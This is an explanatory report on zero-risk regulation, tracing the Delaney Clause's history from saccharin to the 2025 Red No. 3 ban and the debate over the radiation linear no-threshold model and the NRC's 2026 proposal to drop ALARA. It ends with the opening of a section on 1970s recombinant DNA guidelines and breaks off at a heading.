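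Officials at first thought the clause unnecessary, since their own bill already barred unsafe additives. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, quotes a letter from the health department telling Congress that singling out one class of diseases "would be anomalous". The department still accepted the clause, with a small change to require "appropriate" animal tests, because doing so might calm people who wanted cancer mentioned by name. Two years later the department wanted the same clause for colours. Its secretary, Arthur Flemming, argued that the clause left scientists as much room for judgement as was safe, given what anyone then knew about cancer. As Merrill recounts, he also promised that FDA would come back to Congress if science ever gave it grounds to approve a carcinogenic colour, though the law did not require anyone to revisit the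 question.

In 1958, nobody could show a safe dose of a carcinogen. Regulators still generally assume that substances that damage DNA directly have no safe dose. They use the linear no-threshold model, in which risk shrinks in proportion to dose but never reaches zero. But other substances cause tumours only by irritating tissue or upsetting hormones, and a dose too small to do that should cause no cancer.

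The expectation that carcinogens would be rare was wrong. Merrill reports that by the 1980s researchers had found many substances in ordinary food, most of them natural, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals or might do so. The animal tests were also much better at identifying human carcinogens than at ruling out harmless substances. All but one of the known human carcinogens caused cancer in animals, but hundreds of animal carcinogens had no confirmed effect in people.

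### How better detection changed the meaning of "no"

Manufacturers know about the substances they add to food deliberately, such as saccharin, but many others get in by accident, from packaging, animal drugs or impurities in ingredients. The law can treat these as additives too, but only if somebody detects or predicts them. In the 1950s chemists typically measured such traces in parts per million. Later they could measure parts per billion, and for some substances parts per trillion.

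Suppose that a chemical at one part per million in the diet gives people a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer, and that the risk is proportional to the dose.

| Lowest level chemists can detect | Amount in a kilogram of food | Lifetime risk at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part per million | 1 milligram | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 part per billion | 1 microgram | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 part per trillion | 1 nanogram | 1 in 10 billion |

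A rule against any detectable amount of a chemical becomes stricter as instruments improve, even though nobody has amended the rule and the chemical is no more dangerous than before. With the oldest instrument, the rule removes a risk that most people would want to avoid, and the newest extends it to a risk a million times smaller.

The difficulty was clearest with DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave cattle to fatten them. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed as long as government-approved tests found "no residue" in the meat. In the early 1970s, more sensitive tests found DES in beef liver, and FDA ended its use in 1979 after years of litigation. FDA also redefined "no residue." Under rules completed in 1987, a test must be able to detect the amount that would cause one extra cancer in a million lifetimes, and any smaller amount counts as no residue. Because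 this limit is based on risk, more sensitive tests don't tighten it.

Courts accepted some other ways of narrowing the ban. In 1979 a federal appeals court said that FDA could decide a packaging chemical was not an additive if only negligible amounts reached food. In 1984 another court let FDA approve a colour that contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the colour as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. In both cases FDA could avoid the ban by deciding what counted as the additive. It had much less discretion once it had found that an additive itself caused cancer.

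### Saccharin

Saccharin had been on the market since the early 1900s, long before anyone tested it properly for cancer. By 1977 it was the only artificial sweetener Americans could buy, because the FDA had banned its main rival, cyclamate. That year a Canadian experiment confirmed earlier signs of harm. Researchers fed two generations of rats a diet of 5 per cent saccharin, and the males in particular developed more bladder tumours. Critics often said that a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose.

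The FDA proposed a ban on saccharin in April. The public objected strongly, partly on behalf of diabetics, and in November Congress passed a law that stopped the FDA from acting for 18 months. Congress repeatedly extended the moratorium. It also required warning labels on products containing saccharin and notices in the shops that sold them.

Researchers later worked out why the rats got tumours. Rat urine is much more concentrated than human urine and contains far more protein, and large doses of sodium saccharin cause a deposit containing calcium phosphate to form in it. The deposit injures the lining of the bladder. Cells divide to repair the damage, and after months of this some of them become cancerous. Human urine doesn't form this deposit, and studies of people who used saccharin found no consistent rise in bladder cancer.

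The government took a long time to undo its measures against saccharin. The FDA withdrew the proposed ban in 1991. Congress repealed the shop notice in 1996 but kept the warning label until December 2000, several months after federal toxicologists had taken saccharin off their list of suspected carcinogens. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed saccharin from its lists of hazardous substances in 2010. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Problem with Saccharin*, the EPA listing had cost industry practically nothing.

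The proposed ban on saccharin would have taken away a product that many people valued, and no one has since shown that it would have improved health. Congress settled the dispute by exempting saccharin, but it left the clause unchanged, so the same problem could arise with the next additive.

### The attempt to exempt trivial risks

In the 1980s FDA tried to solve the problem more generally. Two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, had caused tumours when animals ate them, but people used them only in cosmetics and drugs for the skin. FDA estimated that the lifetime risk of cancer was at most 1 in 19 billion from the orange dye and 1 in 9 million from the red. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used the products throughout their lives, the red dye would have caused at most about 27 cancers, and the orange dye would have had at most about a 1 in 80 chance of causing even one.

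FDA approved both dyes in August 1986 without denying that they had caused cancer in animals. It relied on an earlier ruling that an agency may overlook trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". In October 1987 the appeals court in Washington overturned the approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* because it found that Congress had been that rigid. Merrill, a former chief counsel of FDA, thinks an exception for trivial risks is arguably good policy if estimates of those risks are reliable, but that the natural reading of the clause leaves no room for one.

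EPA made the same argument for pesticides in processed food and lost in another appeals court in 1992, in *Les v. Reilly*. The courts ruled that only Congress could decide to accept these tiny risks, without finding that the risks mattered.

### How pesticides left the clause

The clause had always allowed some traces of carcinogenic pesticides, although newspapers often said it banned them all. Turner explains that processed food could lawfully contain as much of a pesticide as EPA allowed on the raw crop. Only a residue above that limit counted as a food additive. For example, if the limit on raw tomatoes was one part per million, tomato paste with one part per million was legal. But making paste removes most of the water, which can concentrate the residue to five parts per million, a level the clause prohibited.

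The 1992 ruling meant that EPA would have to withdraw some pesticides it considered acceptable. Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which the House passed by 417 votes to none. The act took all pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applied to them. It instead set a single standard for residues in raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The accompanying report explained this as no more than one extra cancer in a million lifetimes. The act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

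Congress did not repeal the Delaney Clause, though many newspapers reported that it had. As Turner, a consumer lawyer, points out, the clauses for food additives, colours and animal drugs were unchanged. A separate bill, H.R. 3200, would have replaced them with a standard of negligible risk, but it never came to a vote in committee. Its failure is weak evidence that Congress still believed in zero risk, since bills die in committee for many reasons and every member who voted on the pesticide act voted for a measured risk. Turner's better point is that Congress didn't leave the level of risk to the regulators, but gave them a stricter standard than the old balancing of risks against benefits.

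### Red Dye No. 3

The colour clause was still in force when the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned FDA in 2022 to ban Red No. 3, the cherry-red dye in many sweets and frostings. They relied mainly on two studies that one team published together in 1987. Shaheen's *Red Flags for Red 3* reports that male rats in these studies had significantly more thyroid tumours when the dye made up 4 per cent of their diet.

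FDA granted the petition in January 2025, in an order that largely argues against its own result. The order, in the Federal Register (2025), explains that the dye appears to cause the tumours by raising a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Rodents are far more sensitive to this than people, and studies in people have not shown a consistent effect on the hormone. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not get cancer from the dye. FDA put the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, compared with 35.8 milligrams for the dose that had no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. For an adult of 70 kilograms, that is 17.5 milligrams a day against about 2.5 grams. (FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, but the two figures give about 143.)

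FDA concluded that the dye met the general safety standard for colours but had to be banned anyway. It also refused to send the question to an advisory committee, because the only question under the clause was whether the dye had caused cancer, and nobody seriously disputed that it had done so in male rats. The ban takes effect in January 2027 for food and in January 2028 for drugs that people swallow.

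The same rat tumours had led FDA to end the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990. That decision didn't cover food, because FDA had listed the dye permanently for food in 1969 but only provisionally for cosmetics. The dye therefore stayed legal in food for another 35 years. The clause is absolute only once FDA applies it, and FDA didn't apply it to the dye's use in food until outsiders petitioned.

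Shaheen expects manufacturers to challenge the order. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes, so judges would now interpret the clause themselves. This probably won't help the manufacturers much, because a federal appeals court rejected an exception that FDA itself wanted in 1987, even though judges still gave agencies' readings extra weight then.

### Changes in 2026

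Congress had not amended the clause by early December 2026, and FDA was still using it. On 9 November FDA (2026) announced that it would stop allowing methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in the inks that mark fruit and vegetables. Environmental and health groups had petitioned for this under the clause. FDA also withdrew permission to use methylene chloride and two other solvents in making certain food colours, in that case because industry had stopped using them. Both changes take effect on 11 January 2027.

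Methylene chloride is still legal for decaffeinating coffee, though a separate petition is pending (Brown, 2026, *FDA Revokes Some Methylene Chloride Use, But Decaf Decision Still Pending*). FDA refused to ban it in coffee in 1985, arguing that the risk was trivial. Two years later, the court rejected much the same argument for the dyes. A court dismissed a challenge to the coffee decision as premature, so no judge has ruled on its merits. Consumer groups complain that technicalities still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, 2026, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*).

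FDA is also reviewing BHA, a preservative it approved as an additive in 1961. A petition from 1990 linked BHA to tumours of the forestomach, an organ that rodents have and people don't. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes that FDA questioned the tumours' relevance to humans when it gave notice of the petition. If FDA finds that BHA caused the tumours, the order on Red No. 3 suggests that the difference in anatomy won't prevent a ban.

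The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026) would narrow the clause without mentioning it in the relevant section. It would remove "common food ingredients" from the definition of a food additive. These are foods that people ordinarily ate or could buy by the start of 1958, and may include substances derived from them. The food additive clause would no longer cover them, much as it stopped covering pesticides in 1996, but the separate clause for colours would still apply. In testimony that April, EWG (2026), an environmental group, opposed letting hundreds of substances avoid review through "legal redefinitions". The bill was still a draft in August, when CHLPI (2026), a health law centre, pointed out that it would also override state rules on food chemicals. California had banned Red No. 3 in food more than a year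 before FDA did.

### The case for a fixed ban

Samuels's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* makes the usual case against the clause. Toxicologists have known for centuries that a substance's danger depends on the dose, but the clause treats a substance that causes cancer at some dose as dangerous at every dose. Samuels adds that people trust food regulation less when FDA bans a dye while insisting that it is safe, and wants Congress to let FDA use current science.

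Defenders of the clause worry less about the science than about who applies it. Turner doubts that regulators can measure a risk of one in a million, or the combined effect of several permitted chemicals in the same diet. A company can argue for years about a risk estimate and lobby over every assumption in it, but it has much less to argue about if the only question is whether the additive gave rats cancer. The ban is also easy for voters to understand. Turner quotes a campaign group that opposed the 1996 act: "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'"

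The general safety standard already requires FDA to reject a dangerous additive, so the clause changes the outcome only when FDA would otherwise call a carcinogen safe. If FDA is right every time, the clause only removes harmless products. It is worth having only if FDA makes mistakes or gives in to pressure often enough to justify losing those products. Such mistakes are hard to count because a cancer caused by a food additive looks like any other cancer.

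The losses from a ban also vary widely. A ban on saccharin in 1977 would have left diabetics without any artificial sweetener, whereas sweet makers can replace Red No. 3 with another colour at modest cost. A rule that ignores benefits does the least damage where the benefits are small, which may be why colours have gone longest without an exception to the clause.

The clause has survived mainly because its opponents found ways around it instead of repealing it. Congress exempted saccharin when the public was angry and pesticides when farmers and food companies had a lot to lose, which left few people with a strong reason to attack the rest. Few legislators would want to vote for allowing carcinogens in food. The clause did make it harder for officials to give in quietly. When FDA wanted to accept a small risk, advocacy groups could sue the agency and win, and the people who wanted saccharin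 had to get a public vote in Congress. The clause was much less effective against delay, as the 35 years it took to ban Red No. 3 from food show.

The duty to test an additive and prove it safe before selling it doesn't depend on the belief that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. The automatic ban still has a scientific basis for additives that damage DNA but, on FDA's own evidence, not for Red No. 3. Manufacturers will have to colour cherries with something else, and whether the replacement is any safer depends on how well FDA applies the ordinary safety standard.

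## Radiation limits and the assumption that no dose is safe

Like the Delaney Clause, radiation rules assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. Scientists still dispute this assumption for radiation. Nobody has shown whether very small doses cause cancer, and a study big enough to settle the question may never be possible. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconsidered the assumption on the president's orders and decided to keep it, but proposed abolishing the duty that depends on it most.

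### The linear no-threshold model and its rivals

A very large dose of radiation kills so many cells that it burns the skin or destroys the bone marrow. Below a certain dose this doesn't happen at all. But radiation can also damage the DNA of a cell that survives and years later grows into a cancer. The linear no-threshold model, which regulators also apply to chemicals that damage DNA, describes this second kind of harm:

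extra risk of cancer = k × dose

Here k is a constant. The sievert, the unit of dose, measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of body, adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. For gamma rays over the whole body, one sievert equals one gray, the unit without these adjustments. People receive about 2.4 millisieverts (mSv) a year on average from natural sources such as rocks and radon gas. A CT scan of the abdomen adds roughly 10 mSv.

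The model has several rivals:

- On a threshold model, the body repairs all the damage up to some dose, and the risk rises only above it.
- On a curved model, the risk is a × dose + b × dose², so small doses do less harm per unit than large ones. If a and b are both 2.5 per cent, one sievert brings the same 5 per cent risk as a straight line with k at 5 per cent. A tenth of a sievert brings 0.275 per cent, while the straight line gives 0.5.
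- Under hormesis, a small dose stimulates the cell's defences and makes cancer less likely than with no extra radiation.

All of these can fit the same data at high doses, so the argument is about the effects of the lower doses that most nuclear plant workers and neighbours receive.

### Fifty deaths in a million people

A common value for k is 5 per cent per sievert, counting only fatal cancers. If a million people each receive one millisievert, the model predicts

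0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 50 deaths

It also predicts 50 deaths if 10,000 people receive 100 mSv each. The calculation depends only on the collective dose, the average dose multiplied by the number of people.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, recommends the linear model but warns against using it to count deaths from tiny doses to large populations. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation gives similar advice about doses at or below natural background. The value of k comes mostly from much higher doses, and multiplying it by a million multiplies any error in it. Nobody could check the resulting death count either, because about 200,000 of a million Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 400 in either direction.

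The ICRP intends collective dose to be used for comparing options, such as two ways of repairing a radioactive pump. An engineer who picks the repair with the lower collective dose has made a sensible choice even if k is wrong by a factor of two.

### How the model entered regulation

The linear model came from genetics. In 1927 Hermann Muller reported that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found that mutations rose in proportion to the dose. In 1956, during public alarm over fallout from bomb tests, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences applied this finding to human heredity and recommended limits on the public's exposure. The following year the geneticist Edward Lewis argued that the risk of leukaemia also rose in proportion to the dose. Radiation rules have been based on the model since the 1950s, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might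 Add Complications For Cos*.

The original worry about inherited harm has since faded. Researchers have found no clear rise in inherited disease among the children of atomic bomb survivors, and the ICRP now attributes only a few per cent of the total harm from low doses to heredity. By the time that worry faded, cancer among the survivors themselves had given regulators a better reason for the same rules.

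When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its rules in 1991, it acknowledged that cancers at very low doses were "not firmly established". It chose as a matter of policy to use the linear model until there was convincing evidence for a threshold.

The model supports two duties. The first is to keep each person's dose under a numerical limit, which the NRC sets at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. If no dose is safe, a limit can't separate safe doses from unsafe ones, so the regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The NRC tried to make a radiation worker's chance of dying from the job similar to that in other industries. A worker who received the full 50 mSv would run a 1 in 400 risk of death for each year's work, and 40 such years would add up to 10 per cent. That is far higher than in most jobs, so radiation work is comparable to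 other industries only because typical doses are much lower. At 1 mSv a year, the risk is 1 in 20,000 for each year's work.

The second duty is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when they are under the limit. The ICRP first asked for doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the wording to emphasise what is reasonable. The duty follows from the linear model. If every reduction in dose reduces risk, an employer should keep lowering doses until the next reduction costs more than it is worth.

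Regulators can put a price on avoiding radiation dose. The American Institute of Physics gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. One rem is 10 mSv, so shielding that spares ten workers one rem each would be worth up to $52,000. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, this comes to $10.4 million for each death avoided, close to what American agencies will usually pay to save a life.

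ALARA has also made up for a limit that was probably too high. In 1990 the ICRP raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer about fourfold, largely because researchers had recalculated atomic bomb survivors' doses and more of the survivors had died of cancer. It cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The NRC kept its limit at 50, and in 2012 it rejected its staff's advice to prepare a reduction. American workers' doses fell anyway. Workers at the average reactor received a collective dose of about 790 person-rem in 1980 and less than 100 by the late 2010s. ALARA explains only part of the drop, since plants were making extra repairs in 1980 after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators also save money when repairs take less time.

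### The bomb survivors

The most important evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. Researchers estimated each person's dose from where they were and what shielded them, then compared death rates at different doses. A 2012 analysis by Ozasa and colleagues covered 86,611 people, nearly four fifths of whom had received less than 100 milligray. By the end of 2003, 10,929 of them had died of solid cancers, and the researchers attributed about 527 of these deaths to radiation.

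For people exposed at age 30, the risk of dying from a solid cancer at age 70 rose by 42 per cent per gray. A straight line fitted the full range of doses well. Ozasa and colleagues' best estimate of a threshold was zero, but they couldn't rule out one as high as 150 milligray. A 2017 study of new cancer cases, fatal or not, found a straight line for women but an upward curve for men, which would mean less harm at low doses than a straight line implies.

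The 5 per cent follows roughly from the survivors' figure. If 20 per cent of people die of solid cancers, a 42 per cent increase per sievert adds 8.4 percentage points. The ICRP halves this to 4.2 points for small or slow doses, because laboratory experiments suggest that cells repair more of the damage when it arrives gradually. Leukaemia and differences in age and sex account for much of the rest.

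Larger studies could test lower doses directly, but the number of participants needed grows very quickly as the dose falls. This assumes that the model is right and that researchers compare an exposed group with an unexposed group of the same size.

| Dose to each exposed person | Cancer deaths per 10,000, unexposed and exposed | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 2,000 and 2,500 | 500 |
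| 100 mSv | 2,000 and 2,050 | 51,000 |
| 10 mSv | 2,000 and 2,005 | 5.1 million |
| 1 mSv | 2,000 and 2,000.5 | 510 million |

*Numbers needed for an even chance of a statistically significant result.*

Detecting the effect of a dose one-tenth as large requires studying a hundred times as many people. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups being compared could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

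### The nuclear workers

INWORKS, a pooled study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, covers doses closer to those that regulators care about. The workers wore badges that recorded their exposure, so researchers didn't have to reconstruct it as they did for survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings. Richardson and colleagues published results in 2023 for 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The workers' career doses averaged about 20 milligray.

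The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. At doses below 100 milligray, the slope was about twice as steep. The workers received their radiation slowly, so on the ICRP's reasoning their slope should have been about half the survivors', but it was slightly steeper than theirs. INWORKS is therefore evidence against both a threshold near 100 milligray and the usual discount for slow exposure.

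The study is much weaker evidence about the lowest doses. Below 20 milligray, the estimated effect was still positive, but the confidence interval extended well below zero. The average worker's dose of 20 milligray would raise the risk of dying from cancer by only about 1 per cent of its normal level. Most of the workers' records didn't show whether they smoked, but removing lung cancer from the analysis made little difference, which suggests that smoking doesn't explain the result.

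### What the expert reviews concluded

Expert bodies have reviewed this evidence several times, and most support the linear model. In its 2006 report, BEIR VII, a National Academies committee judged that the evidence was consistent with a straight line and no threshold. It estimated that a dose of 100 mSv would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 of the 100 would get cancer from other causes.

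In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which advises American regulators under a charter from Congress, graded 29 epidemiological studies on how well they supported the linear model. Five gave strong support, six moderate, nine weak to moderate, and five none, while four were inconclusive. The council made a judgement about policy as well as science when it concluded that no other model was more practical or prudent for protecting people.

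The French academies of science and medicine looked at largely the same evidence in 2005 and came to a different view. They doubted that risk stayed proportional to dose below about 100 mSv, and doubted it even more below 10 mSv, because cells appear to handle small amounts of damage differently.

### The critics' case

The French argument from biology is probably the critics' best. Cells constantly repair damage to their DNA, most of it caused by their own ordinary chemistry, and a badly damaged cell often self-destructs. Some experiments also show that a small dose prepares cells to withstand a larger one.

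Supporters of the assumption answer that radiation can break both strands of DNA close together, and cells often repair such breaks badly. Radiation also arrives in separate tracks. At a low enough dose, most cells receive one track or none, so halving the dose halves the number of cells hit but leaves the damage inside each hit cell unchanged. Risk would then rise in proportion to dose. This explains the initial damage well, but a damaged cell still has to get past the body's other defences before it becomes a cancer, and nobody knows whether those defences work equally well at every dose.

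Critics also point to places with high natural radiation. On the coast of Kerala in India, the sand contains thorium, and some residents receive several times the normal background dose. Nair and colleagues followed 69,958 people there for about ten years and reported in 2009 that cancer did not rise with dose. They estimated that risk fell by 13 per cent per gray, but the confidence interval ran from a 58 per cent fall to a 46 per cent rise, which barely includes the 42 per cent rise seen in the bomb survivors. The Kerala data are therefore evidence against a steep rise in risk with dose, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a shallow rise from none.

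The evidence for hormesis is weaker. In 1995 the physicist Bernard Cohen compared about 1,600 American counties and found less lung cancer where homes contained more radon. But people smoked less in many of the counties with high radon. Darby and colleagues later pooled European studies that measured radon in individual homes and asked each person about smoking, and found that lung cancer rose in proportion to radon.

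In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear model, partly on the grounds that small doses might be beneficial, an idea known as hormesis. The petitions also proposed doubling the workers' limit, raising the public's limit to match, and ending the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC rejected them in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. It also defended ALARA, explaining that the rule required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

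### The American reconsideration

President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. The order said the two "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", as quoted by AIP. For example, it said, plants must protect people from less radiation than they get from nature.

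The Department of Energy, which sets the rules for its own nuclear sites, acted first. It dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and cited "economic and operational burdens". E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) reports that Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado called ALARA a "foundational safeguard" for workers and their neighbours.

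In July the NRC published its own proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), which largely rejects the president's scientific criticism. The agency concludes that the linear model is still the most appropriate one available and that no alternative is ready for use in regulation. It also considered a simple pass-or-fail limit, under which a plant would have no further duties once doses were below the limit, and found that current evidence doesn't support one. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv.

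But the NRC would remove ALARA from its rules. It argues that the word "reasonably" no longer limits what licensees do. Licensees fear penalties, so they tend to use any available way of reducing doses, however little it achieves. Many set a price for each person-rem avoided that is well above the NRC's own. The agency proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as doses reach set levels, for example through more shielding or planning, to make sure that nobody exceeds the limit.

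The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for exposure "are not changing" (McDermott (2026), in the Associated Press story *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). That is true of the basic figures, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits, and would let licensees apply case by case for higher limits on public exposure.

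The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposes the change. Its *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model but removed the principle that follows from it. This is the proposal's weakest point. Under the linear model, which the NRC keeps, a worker who gets 40 mSv a year faces forty times the extra risk of one who gets 1 mSv. The graded approach aims to prevent doses above 50 mSv, which is a different goal from reducing doses that are already under 50 mSv.

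The NRC could have kept the ALARA duty and capped it at the agency's own price of $5,200 per person-rem. A licensee would then have had to buy any protection that cost less than that, and could have refused anything more expensive without breaking the rule. The agency argues that merely clarifying ALARA would not last, because the industry's habits are too strong. It may be right about the habits, but a binding price would legally limit the duty rather than just clarify it.

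Public comment closed on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The executive order called for final rules by late November. On 22 October the NRC finalised a separate rule on test data from government reactors and described it as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data*, 2026). This implies that the radiation rule was still a proposal then.

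### Which duties stand under each model

| If the truth is | Limits on each person's dose | Duty to reduce doses below the limits |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line | Needed to cap individual risk | Worthwhile at a reasonable price |
| A line that is steeper at low doses | Needed, and probably too high | Worth more than regulators now assume |
| A curve with less harm at low doses | Needed | Most useful near the limits |
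| A threshold | Needed, at or below the threshold | No reason below the threshold |
| A benefit from low doses | Needed for higher doses | Harmful at low doses |

Numerical limits remain in every row because everyone agrees that large doses cause cancer. A threshold would not always favour the nuclear industry. If doses were safe only up to 10 mSv a year, the public limit could rise tenfold, but the workers' limit of 50 mSv would be five times too high.

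Training, warning signs and dose measurement also make sense under any of the models. The measurements have also helped research, since INWORKS could test the linear model only because employers had kept badge records for decades. The NRC now proposes that licensees report monitoring results only above a certain dose. If licensees also kept fewer records of small doses, researchers would lose some of the data they need to settle the dispute.

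Regulators can be wrong about thresholds too. The rules treat cataracts as an injury that happens only above a certain dose, and limit the dose to the lens of the eye to 150 mSv a year. The ICRP has since lowered its estimate of that threshold to 500 milligray, and some researchers doubt that a threshold exists. The NRC would keep the limit because one year's dose is less than half the new threshold. But the ICRP applies its figure to the total dose over many years, and a worker at the limit would exceed it in the fourth year.

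### What it costs to be wrong

The NRC expects its proposal to save the industry, the states and itself a total of about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase in collective dose of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out those savings. Spread over 100,000 workers, that is an extra 0.2 mSv each, about as much as a person gets from nature in a month. The linear model predicts one additional death from each year of this extra exposure, or about four if risk rises with dose as steeply as INWORKS found below 100 milligray. If there is a threshold above these doses, the extra exposure would cause no deaths.

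Doses may not rise even that much. The NRC expects its remaining rules and the industry's own practices to keep doses low, and existing licensees could carry on as before. Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive more than they do now.

Too much caution can also kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, more than 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after a rushed evacuation, though the officials who ordered it couldn't know how much radiation was coming. The NRC argues that excessive caution has done wider harm by discouraging nuclear power. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that, in Europe, coal killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of electricity and gas about 2.8, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours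 a year. If ALARA prevented one from being built, replacing its output could kill about 200 people a year with coal or about 22 with gas. Both figures are much larger than the one to four deaths that the linear model predicts from slightly higher doses.

Nobody has shown that ALARA has prevented a reactor from being built. The NRC's estimate of savings, which leaves out benefits it couldn't quantify, comes to about $100,000 a year per American reactor even if reactors received all of it. Nieh doesn't expect existing plants to change much, and thinks the main gain would be clearer requirements for companies designing new ones. The case for dropping ALARA therefore depends less on the biological effects of low doses than on how much ALARA adds to the cost of a new reactor, which the NRC has not published.

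## Recombinant DNA rules and the hazard that did not appear

In the 1970s, biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from other species might escape from laboratories and spread disease. They could test this fear fairly quickly, whereas researchers may never be able to settle whether tiny doses of radiation cause cancer. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the country's medical research, restricted such experiments in 1976. As evidence grew that the most common experiments were harmless, it loosened the rules five times between January 1979 and April 1982.

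### Joining DNA from different species

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses one enzyme to cut a gene out of an organism's DNA and another to join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies it each time it divides, so a flask of bacteria can soon hold billions of copies of the gene. Most researchers used the K-12 strain of *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

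The worry about recombinant DNA began in June 1971, when Robert Pollack, then teaching a laboratory course, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Pollack feared that the bacteria might give people cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments of this kind, along with some that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

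### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume behind suitable barriers. The technical claim behind the barriers was that altered bacteria might survive outside the laboratory and that the added DNA might then make people ill. Participants judged the danger mainly by the source of the DNA. DNA from mammals, and especially from primates, seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect humans, so it required more precautions than DNA from a frog or a yeast.

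Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that these ratings were guesses. They called them "interim assignments", to be raised or lowered with experience, and thought many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they seemed. They also listed open questions, beginning with how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. Molecular biologists generally didn't do that kind of research, so they would need help from people who studied infections.

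NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, and they bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded. Each permitted experiment needed two kinds of containment:

- Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered exhaust air. Time's *Doomsday* gives harmless bacterial genes as an example of P1 work, and tumour viruses or primate cells as examples of P4.
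- Biological containment meant using bacteria that could hardly live anywhere else. EK1 was ordinary K-12. EK2 was a strain so weakened that at most one cell in 100 million could keep the added DNA going outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals or people had confirmed.

A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion cells. If someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten cells would survive, while a ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000. This is partly why the guidelines forbade cultures above ten litres if the DNA was known to make something harmful. They also forbade some experiments at any scale, such as cloning genes for potent toxins.

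The source of the DNA soon proved an awkward proxy for risk. Under the 1976 rules, cloning a human gene in *E. coli* required, in practice, a P4 laboratory. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the gene for human insulin had to borrow one from the British military at Porton Down. Genentech, a new Californian company, built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated much more leniently, and announced its success that September. Bacteria that made insulin would have posed much the same risk however the gene had been produced.

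### Testing the fear

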